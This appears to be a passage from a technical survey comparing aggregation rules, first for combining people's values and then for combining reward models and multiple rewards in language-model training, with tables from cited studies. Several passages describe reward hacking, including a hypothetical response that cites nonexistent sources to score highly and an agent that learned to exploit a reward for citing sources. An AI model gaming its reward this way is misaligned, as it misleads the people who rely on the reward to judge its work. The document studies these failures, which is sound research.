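The two rules produce almost the same ranking and treat the minority almost equally well when the angle between the groups' values is up to 90 degrees, but they diverge quickly beyond that. At 170 degrees, where the groups disagree about almost everything, the arithmetic mean gives nearly a third of the population almost no say. If the groups' values were exactly opposite, it would give a minority of 49% nothing.

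Baharav and colleagues found in two-group simulations that all five rules served both groups well when the angle between the groups was 90 degrees or less. As the angle approached 180 degrees, the arithmetic mean, the geometric median and Borda all moved towards the majority's ranking, while the angular mean and PSB still gave each group at least its proportional share. Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean does this for any number of groups and features, provided the options are spread evenly in all directions.

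The majority can do even better by exaggerating. With groups 90 degrees apart and an honest minority of 30%, the majority can tilt its reported vector 25 degrees further from the minority's, and the arithmetic mean then points where the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group can gain by changing its report. Following a randomly chosen voter in each decision would give the minority its fair share on average and remove the incentive to lie, but it would leave each decision to chance.

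### Making real populations more divided

To test the rules on more divided populations, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features in each dataset that most increased the variation in voters' angles. For kidneys, these were a patient's history of alcoholism and criminal record. Some voters' vectors now pointed in exactly opposite directions. The vector rules differed by up to 16 degrees for the Moral Machine and 33 degrees for food donations, but by no more than 6 degrees for kidneys.

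Baharav and colleagues report how often the result agrees with the worst-off voter as a multiple of an equal share, which with 404 voters is agreement on one pair in 404. This table converts their figures into the percentage of all pairs on which that voter agrees with the result.

| Rule | Food donations | Kidneys | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Angular mean | 15% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
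| Geometric median | 4% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Borda | 9% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| PSB | 30% | 19% | 22% |

With all the original features, the worst-off voter agreed with every rule on about 58% of pairs for food donations, 33% for kidneys and 81% for the Moral Machine.

For kidneys, the arithmetic mean gives the worst-off voter 0.3 of an equal share and the angular mean gives 3.3, even though the two vectors are less than 3 degrees apart. This tenfold difference reflects a small change in agreement, from 0.1% of pairs to 0.8%. A voter with nearly opposite values loses almost every time under either rule. PSB does far better because it can adjust each ranking to compensate voters who have lost out so far. For this voter, using one fixed set of weights matters much more than which mean produces it.

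An equal share is also a weak test of how a rule treats groups. The test counts each kidney voter separately, so a rule could pass even if 120 voters with similar values, 30% of the total, each agreed with the result on only 1% of pairs. In the two-group case, the angular mean's result would agree with a group that size on 30% of the disputed pairs.

Dropping the other features makes the populations artificial, because people often agree about the features that were dropped. Baharav and colleagues also tried to select strongly divided samples of voters while keeping all the features, but the voters were too alike. However, if two patients match on everything except alcoholism and criminal record, a weighted score ranks them by those two features alone. People may therefore disagree sharply about such cases even when the full data show little disagreement on average.

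### When one option suits everyone

Whether rules agree also depends on the options. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 1,535 two-player scenarios about risks such as military escalation. Each scenario has four possible outcomes, with a payoff for each player. The same outcomes were best under the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian functions in 90% of the scenarios, and all the exceptions were games of Chicken.

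In Chicken, each player can hold back or push ahead, and both do worst if neither holds back. Suppose each gets 3 if both hold back and 0 if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| One pushes ahead | 5, 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Both push ahead | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

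The first two outcomes tie for the highest sum, while holding back has the highest product and minimum. If the payoff for pushing ahead alone were 6, the unequal outcome would have the highest sum. Disagreements in the benchmark usually come from such ties, so a utilitarian could still accept the outcome that ranks highest under the other two functions.

The 90% agreement depends heavily on the mix of games. Chicken accounts for 379 of the scenarios, and the functions disagree in roughly 40% of those. In Stag Hunt, both hunters do best by hunting together, so any function that rewards higher payoffs picks that outcome. Cobben and colleagues had good reason to report only utilitarian results for this benchmark, but the agreement might not carry over to conflicts where one player's gain is usually the other's loss.

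*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) makes it possible to bound how much two rules can conflict. The options are policies, which are complete plans for what an AI system should do in each situation. A person's satisfaction with a policy is measured by the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better. A policy's Borda score is the sum of these shares across people. One egalitarian rule, max-quantile, chooses the policy whose lowest share is highest.

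If the max-quantile policy gives each of n people a share of at least q, its Borda score is at least qn. No policy can score more than n, so the max-quantile policy achieves at least a fraction q of the best possible Borda score. If q is 0.95, choosing this policy over the Borda winner lowers the Borda score by at most 5%. Alamdari and colleagues prove that q can always reach 1/e, or about 0.37, but in some conflicts it can't go much higher. The bound then allows the two rules to differ much more.

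*Policy Aggregation* was also an early attempt to compare rules on whole policies. In its simulation, an agent can inspect only one of five warehouses at a time, and people care about different warehouses. The comparison included max-quantile, Borda, approval voting at two thresholds, and the utilitarian and egalitarian functions.

### Coarse outcomes and fixed budgets

Two rules can also appear to agree because the options are described too coarsely. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) generated choices between three proposals that would benefit three equally large groups, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit. By their count, when each benefit could only be 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the Nash product disagreed in 0.8% of 19,657 cases. When benefits could take any value in that range, the two rules disagreed about 17% of the time.

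With only three possible values, the two functions can strictly disagree about a pair of proposals only when one gives 51 to every group and the other gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third. The second has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but its product is about a thirteenth as large. Finer values allow many more pairs in which one proposal has a slightly higher sum and the other is more equal.

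Moore and colleagues then asked people to choose the best compromise in cases where the functions disagreed. People strongly preferred the Nash choice. So people may care which function is used when the two disagree, even where that is rare.

A fixed budget can also make rules disagree. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget on collecting people's real preferences when an AI model guesses the rest. Suppose each answer collected removes 0.11 units of error for one group and 0.10 for another. Under a rule that maximises average accuracy, the budget would go to the first group until there was nothing left to ask it, whereas a rule that favours poorly represented people would direct money to the second group once the first was represented more accurately.

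Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the average can leave one group very inaccurately represented even when the budget could meet both groups' minimum needs. In their experiments, changing the welfare function shifted gains among the whole population, the worst-represented tenth and a chosen target group. Allocations with similar average gains can therefore help different people.

### Statements that a minority could block

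*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) compares voting rules for choosing a statement that represents common ground. The researchers ask whether a minority would have good reason to block the chosen statement. On their definition, 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The larger the group, the smaller this set can be.

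In each trial, a language model simulated 100 varied voters. It wrote a statement for each voter and ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. Each rule used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The table shows how many percentage points the blocking threshold would have to rise, on average, before no group could block the winner, so lower is better. Veto-by-consumption is designed to avoid statements that a group could block, and Schulze is a Condorcet method.

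| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare | Policing | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto-by-consumption | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Borda | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 1.58 | 2.68 | 1.28 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.72 |

The rules had the same order from best to worst on all six topics tested, and plurality always did worse than choosing a statement at random. With 20 voters and 20 statements, a statement can win under plurality with only a few first-place votes, even if everyone else dislikes it. On rankings from real voters, Borda was again the best of the ordinary rules and plurality the worst.

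The gap between Borda and plurality was nearly eight times as large for abortion as for trust in institutions, which suggests that the rule matters more on divisive topics. But the gap was larger for policing than for healthcare, even though Chooi and colleagues classed healthcare as one of the three more polarised topics. Their measure of polarisation may partly explain this, because it uses the distance of the average rating from the middle of the scale, which can be large when nearly everyone leans the same way. The figures also don't show how often two rules chose the same statement, since different statements can be equally hard to block.

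Chooi and colleagues give an example of how majority rule can fail when people's values diverge. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method would choose the insult. A minority of 49% could block it, because all its members prefer the other 99 statements.

Their results also help show how much a small set of candidates limits the choice. By their formula, if 16 statements are drawn, there is at least a 95% chance that raising the threshold by about 19 points would leave one that can't be blocked. Reducing that increase to one point takes about 300 statements. These are worst-case guarantees, and 20 statements were enough for excellent results in the simulations. But no rule can choose a statement that the model never wrote. When all the simulated voters were conservative, a statement on abortion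 that a model wrote without information about the voters scored 27.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the general population.

### Predicting when rules will disagree

The best predictor of whether rules agree is whether some option is acceptable to nearly everyone. Most reasonable rules will choose such an option, or one that people like about as much, even if people's values differ widely. Bakker and colleagues' system searched for statements that nearly everyone could accept, and most games in GT-HarmBench have an outcome like this. With a fixed budget, there is often no such option, because giving more to one group means giving less to another. A few extreme valuations can then decide the result under one rule and have little influence under another, as happened in the moral parliaments.

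For scoring vectors, a large angle between individual voters is only a weak sign that the rules will disagree. The main kidney study had voters 147 degrees apart, but the vector rules still agreed because the voters were spread around a common direction. Sizeable groups more than 90 degrees apart are a much stronger sign. An analyst should check the contested features separately for such groups, since agreement about life expectancy can hide a split over criminal records.

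Rules are likely to agree when the options are few or similar, so their agreement in those cases is uninformative. An organisation that wants to know whether its choice of rule matters should add options that differ on the contested points, including some that raise the average while making a minority worse off. It should then compare the rules on pairs of options that people rank differently, because pairs that everyone ranks the same way raise the agreement rate whichever rules it tests.

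Most of the evidence for large differences between rules comes from simulated voters or from real populations that researchers had made more divided. In unaltered data on people's values, the rules mostly agree, though pooled responses in the Moral Machine and similar candidates in the consensus statements may have concealed some of the conflict.

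## Whether agreement survives optimisation of a combined reward

Developers use a combined reward to find high-scoring responses through best-of-n selection, or to make such responses more likely through reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model. Two aggregation rules that rank ordinary responses almost identically may differ in how they rank the rare responses that this search finds. The search can also keep raising the reward after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or begun to decline, which researchers call overoptimisation.

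### The cost of selecting by a different score

Let A and B be two ways of scoring a response, such as the mean and the median of the same five reward models. Assume that both are standardised and jointly normal, with correlation r. Then B = rA + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of A. Let mₙ be the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. Choosing the best of n responses by A gives an expected A of mₙ. The choice has no effect on Z, which still averages zero, so the expected B is r·mₙ. Choosing by B itself would have given mₙ, so:

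loss on B = (1 − r)·mₙ

At r = 0.95, the loss is 0.09 standard deviations for n = 16, where mₙ is 1.77, and 0.16 for n = 1,000, where mₙ is 3.24. The loss grows slowly with n, roughly like √(2 ln n), and is always 5% of the gain B could have had. Under these assumptions, the choice of rule doesn't matter much more as n increases.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give figures that can test this formula. They trained reward models on the same human preferences, starting from language models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. One reward model chose the best of n summaries of a Reddit post, and the others scored its choice. The table shows the results for their largest reward models.

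| Summaries drawn | Gain by the selecting model's score | Gain by the other models' scores | Share of gain kept | Two models choose the same summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 76% | 78% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 76% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.68 | 76% | 26% |

The gap between the two gains more than triples, but the share kept stays at 76%, as the formula predicts for a correlation of 0.76. With smaller reward models and on a second task, the share fell as n grew, but by less than four percentage points. At n = 64, two models chose different summaries about three-quarters of the time, yet most of the gain carried over. The other models may share some of the selecting model's errors, so people might have confirmed less of the gain.

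A similar result holds for reinforcement learning, which usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that ideal training on A changes the average B by:

Cov(B, e^(A/β)) / E[e^(A/β)]

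Both terms refer to the original model's responses. If the scores are standardised and jointly normal with correlation r, training on A raises A by 1/β and B by r/β, so it loses a fraction 1 − r of the gain in B that training on B would give. But because the weight e^(A/β) grows exponentially with the score, the result at small β depends almost entirely on how A and B are related among the responses that score highest on A, which an ordinary sample may not contain.

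### When the correlation holds only for ordinary responses

Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 follow the pattern above with r = 0.95. The other one exploits a flaw in A, perhaps by citing impressive sources that do not exist, and scores 6 on A and −2 on B. The table gives the expected score on B when a developer selects responses by their score on A.

| Responses drawn | B without the flaw | B with the flaw | Loss with the flaw, compared with selecting by B |
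|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.68 | 1.62 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 1.97 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.08 | −0.13 | 3.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.66 | −2.00 | 5.85 |

With the flaw, more searching first improves B and then makes it worse than it is for the average response. At n = 1,000, the loss is about 20 times what the simple formula gives. An ordinary check would probably miss the problem, because a random sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no flawed ones, and even in an unlimited sample the correlation only falls from 0.95 to 0.92. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. In this example, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 raises the share of flawed responses after ideal training from about 2% to 96%.

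Real reward models become less accurate outside the range of their training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected responses during reinforcement learning and separated those containing a token (a word or part of a word) that the reward model's training data did not support at that point in the text. A larger model then judged whether each response was better than one from the original model. The reward model agreed with the larger model on 75.91% of comparisons for supported responses but only 58.10% for unsupported ones (guessing would give 50%). Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

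### Three ways to combine reward models

One common defence is to train several reward models for the same goal and combine their scores R₁, …, Rₖ into one. Researchers mainly use three rules:

- The mean is R̄ = (1/k)ΣRᵢ.
- The worst case is the lowest of the scores, min Rᵢ.
- The uncertainty-weighted score is R̄ − c·(1/k)Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)², which subtracts the variance of the scores times a chosen constant c.

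Suppose five reward models all give response X a score of 1. Four of them give response Y 0.5, and the fifth overrates it at 4. Y has the higher mean score, 1.2 to 1, but X has the higher worst-case score, 1 to 0.5. X also scores higher under the uncertainty-weighted rule, which subtracts c times the variance from the mean. Y's variance is 1.96, so with c = 0.5 its score falls to 0.22, while X's stays at 1. If all five models overrated Y at 4, Y would score higher under all three rules.

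The minimum and the median also require the models to share a zero point, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### The 2023 experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the three rules in a simulation. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, labelling the training data and grading the final answers. Each ensemble had five reward models of the same size (7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters) that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Best-of-n chose from up to 12,500 responses, and reinforcement learning with PPO ran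 for 3,000 steps, or 6,000 with the largest reward models.

The table shows how often each ensemble's final answer beat that of a single reward model, with the 25% label noise.

| Method and reward model size | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

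Under best-of-n, the rules differed by one to four points. With 44-million-parameter models they were even closer, at 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the uncertainty-weighted score. Under reinforcement learning, the mean was seven or eight points behind, and with the smallest models it was hardly better than a single reward model. With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when Coste and colleagues trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the uncertainty-weighted score. The mean probably fell behind because training on it led to responses that one or two models overrated.

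A KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation under either cautious rule. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced its performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and larger reward models, with 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared five-model ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ones whose members were pretrained separately, and used a still larger reward model to grade the results. Their cautious rule subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance. The table shows how often the answers selected by best-of-n with the largest ensembles beat the starting model's answers.

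| Rule | Summaries, shared pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Helpful answers, shared pretraining | Helpful answers, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

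In every column, the rules are within 2.4 points of one another and the mean ranks first. For summaries, pretraining the models separately raised the mean's win rate by more than any change of rule did.

The rules produced different results under strong reinforcement learning, at least with the smallest reward models. This table shows the larger model's score for helpful answers as a falling KL penalty makes the optimisation stronger.

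| KL penalty | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.34 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| 0.025 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The first three columns are for ensembles with separate pretraining. The gap between their best and worst rules is 0.04 at the largest penalty and 0.58 at the smallest, where every ensemble was overoptimised. The table has no margins of error, so part of the gap may be chance. In both studies the rule seemed to matter more under strong optimisation, but at this table's smallest penalty the mean did best and the cautious rule worst, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues found. The inputs mattered even more than the rule, since separate pretraining raised the mean's score by 1.18 at the smallest penalty.

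Some of the flaws were common to all five reward models. After reinforcement learning on the mean, about half the helpful answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers that people had preferred. Summaries also doubled in length. Training on individual members of the ensemble tended to produce the same flaws, so a more cautious aggregation rule would probably not have prevented them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, training on its mean approaches training on the average score of all such models, and the gap shrinks like one over the square root of the ensemble's size. Averaging therefore removes independent errors but leaves any shared bias. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect this bias from the scores alone.

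Later work supports this more pessimistic view. Dai and colleagues tested worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles of four reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and found that overoptimisation remained a problem. Their own method, which discourages responses unlike the reward model's training data, avoided it.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case idea without reward models. The method trains several language models on separate parts of the preference data and favours responses that have a reasonable probability under all of them. On models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, it did better than ordinary preference training. The two methods differ in both their inputs and their rule, so the comparison can't show how much the worst-case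 rule contributes.

Some aggregation rules are bad choices. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) scores each step of a mathematical solution and combines the step scores to choose the best of n solutions. The mean and the minimum both worked well, but the maximum did poorly because one good step can't make up for an error elsewhere.

### One formula for all three rules

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that the mean, the worst case and the uncertainty-weighted score are all versions of one pessimistic reward. They treat the true reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p that an ensemble's scores can approximate. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays a price of β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The adversary's best choice multiplies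 the probability of each possible reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, so low rewards become more likely. The response then gets the score:

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

If β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and the score is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest reward, which gives the worst case. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with c = 1/(2β).

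The table shows the scores these rules give to response Y from the earlier example and to its mirror image, in which four models give 1.9 and the fifth gives −1.6. Response X scores 1 under every rule.

| Rule | One model overrates the response | One model objects to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Exact formula, β = 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | 0.72 | −0.10 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, c = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
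| Worst case | 0.50 | −1.60 |

Both sets of scores have a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.96, so the uncertainty-weighted rule gives 0.22 whether one model scores the response much higher than the others or much lower. In the first case, 0.22 is also lower than any model's score, a problem that Hahami and colleagues point out for small β. The exact formula ranks Y above X only when β is above about 4.1.

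Choosing a rule means making an assumption about uncertainty. Someone who uses the mean assumes that disagreement between the models can safely be ignored, while someone who uses the worst case assumes that the most negative model may be right about every response. Whether uncertainty should lower or raise the score is also an assumption. Starting from a different point, Hahami and colleagues derive an equally simple formula, β log E[e^(r/β)], in which uncertainty *raises* the score.

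Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β here as in the KL penalty, which would remove the need to tune c. They present this as a simplification, but the two βs serve different purposes. With the penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, c would be 50, a hundred times their value of 0.5. Five reward models also give only a rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71% even if the scores are normally distributed. If all the models make the same mistake, their scores have no spread, so the formula gives the same result for every β.

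### Several goals in one reward

The reward models in these ensembles all estimate the same thing, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Developers also combine rewards for different goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may score high on one and low on the other without either score being wrong. Taking the minimum then serves a different purpose. It stops a high score on one goal from making up for a low score on the other, just as an egalitarian welfare function does with different people's welfare.

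Optimisation can bring goals into conflict even when they don't conflict in ordinary responses. Early in training, many responses are poor in both respects, and every reasonable rule rewards improving both. Once the easy improvements are gone, the model can gain on one goal only by giving up some of the other. Whether the rule matters then depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose the best available responses satisfy √h + √s = 1, where h is helpfulness and s is harmlessness. The sum is highest when one goal scores 1 and the other 0, while the product and the minimum are highest when each scores 0.25. If the best responses satisfy h² + s² = 1 instead, the sum, product and minimum are all highest when each goal scores about 0.71.

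Developers can also learn the rule from data. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) trained separate 1.8-billion-parameter scorers for different qualities, such as empathy and richness of content in role-play, and a small neural network to combine what they had learned. The combined model matched human preferences six to eight percentage points more often than the comparison methods, which included mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles. But Quan also trained the scorers on new labels for each quality, so the improvement doesn't come from the combining rule alone.

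### Adding rewards before or after normalising them

Recent studies of training on several rewards mostly use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the response. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them up.

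Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, with one point for being correct and one for being short.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO treats A, B and C identically. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, GRPO can't distinguish two sets of rewards with the same weighted sum. GDPO, which normalises each reward before summing, favours A because correct answers are rarer in this group, so the correctness reward has a smaller standard deviation. GDPO therefore has implicit weights that change from one group to the next.

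Liu and colleagues overstate the difference in one of their examples. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added, so GDPO gives all three responses zero advantage, not the non-zero advantages Liu and colleagues claim. GDPO can separate responses with equal totals only if some other response in the group has a different total.

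The experiments show when the formula for combining rewards changed the trained model. The mathematics models were rewarded for correct answers and for staying under a length limit. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH is an easier test.

| Model size and measure | Added first (GRPO) | Normalised first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, AIME accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion, AIME accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
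| 7 billion, MATH accuracy | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| 7 billion, Codeforces programming tests passed | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| 1.5 billion, correct format when using tools | 76.3% | 80.7% |

The gap was largest for the smallest model on the hardest test. GRPO training reduced that model's accuracy below its starting 29.8%, while GDPO kept it almost unchanged and produced fewer overlong answers. On MATH and the programming tests, the 7-billion-parameter models had almost the same accuracy under either formula. In programming, where Liu and colleagues also rewarded code that ran without errors, 1.8% of programs had bugs under GDPO and 2.5% under GRPO.

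Some developers leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This smaller change to the formula had a much larger effect when Liu and colleagues tested it in the tool-use task. Average accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of responses in the correct format fell from 76.3% to zero. If they had compared only accuracy, the division would have seemed hardly to matter.

Normalisation can also undo the weights a developer chooses. Suppose two responses both fail the main task, and one earns a bonus of 0.01 for style. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, as if the bonus had been 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that earn a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes two related problems with adding rewards before normalising.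 The reward with the largest scale dominates the total, and when two rewards move in opposite directions, the total may hardly vary, so dividing by its small standard deviation magnifies noise.

### Why changing the weights may do little

Liu and colleagues also reduced the weight on length for a 7-billion-parameter model. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The model learned to write short answers within about 100 training steps because this was much easier than solving the problems, and a moderately smaller reward was still enough to teach it. This cause differs from the one behind the general insensitivity of composites to their weights, since correctness and length were competing in this task.

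Changing the form of the rule had a larger effect. When the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, GRPO's share of overlong AIME answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2% and its accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%. GDPO's share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3% and its accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. With this conditional reward, changing the weight also had a more predictable effect.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes the same weakness in a weighted sum of rewards for an AI agent. The agent could earn points for basing its answer on sources even if the answer was wrong, and it learned to exploit this during training.

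Another approach is to adjust the weights during training. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, find that fixed weights steer training towards whichever rewards are easiest to earn. Their method gives more weight to rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving, and less to those near their maximum. It did better than fixed weights and other adaptive methods on structured reasoning, writing with citations and open-ended alignment.

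Equal weights may also give the criteria unequal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study rewards in which a language model judges a response against a list of criteria. The score for each criterion measures how much more likely the judge is to answer "yes" than "no". For each criterion, they compare the average score of responses that meet it with the average score of those that do not. If the difference is 30 for one criterion and 15 for another, the first has twice the influence on the total, even with equal weights. On one dataset, the differences averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

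Fan and colleagues found that using the correct labels to rescale the scores, so that this difference was the same for every criterion, reduced the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small difference magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. They got better results by setting upper and lower limits based on the scores in each group, so that no criterion could contribute too much to the gap between two responses. This method ranked responses more accurately than the others they compared, and using it as a training reward produced the model with the best score on a writing benchmark.
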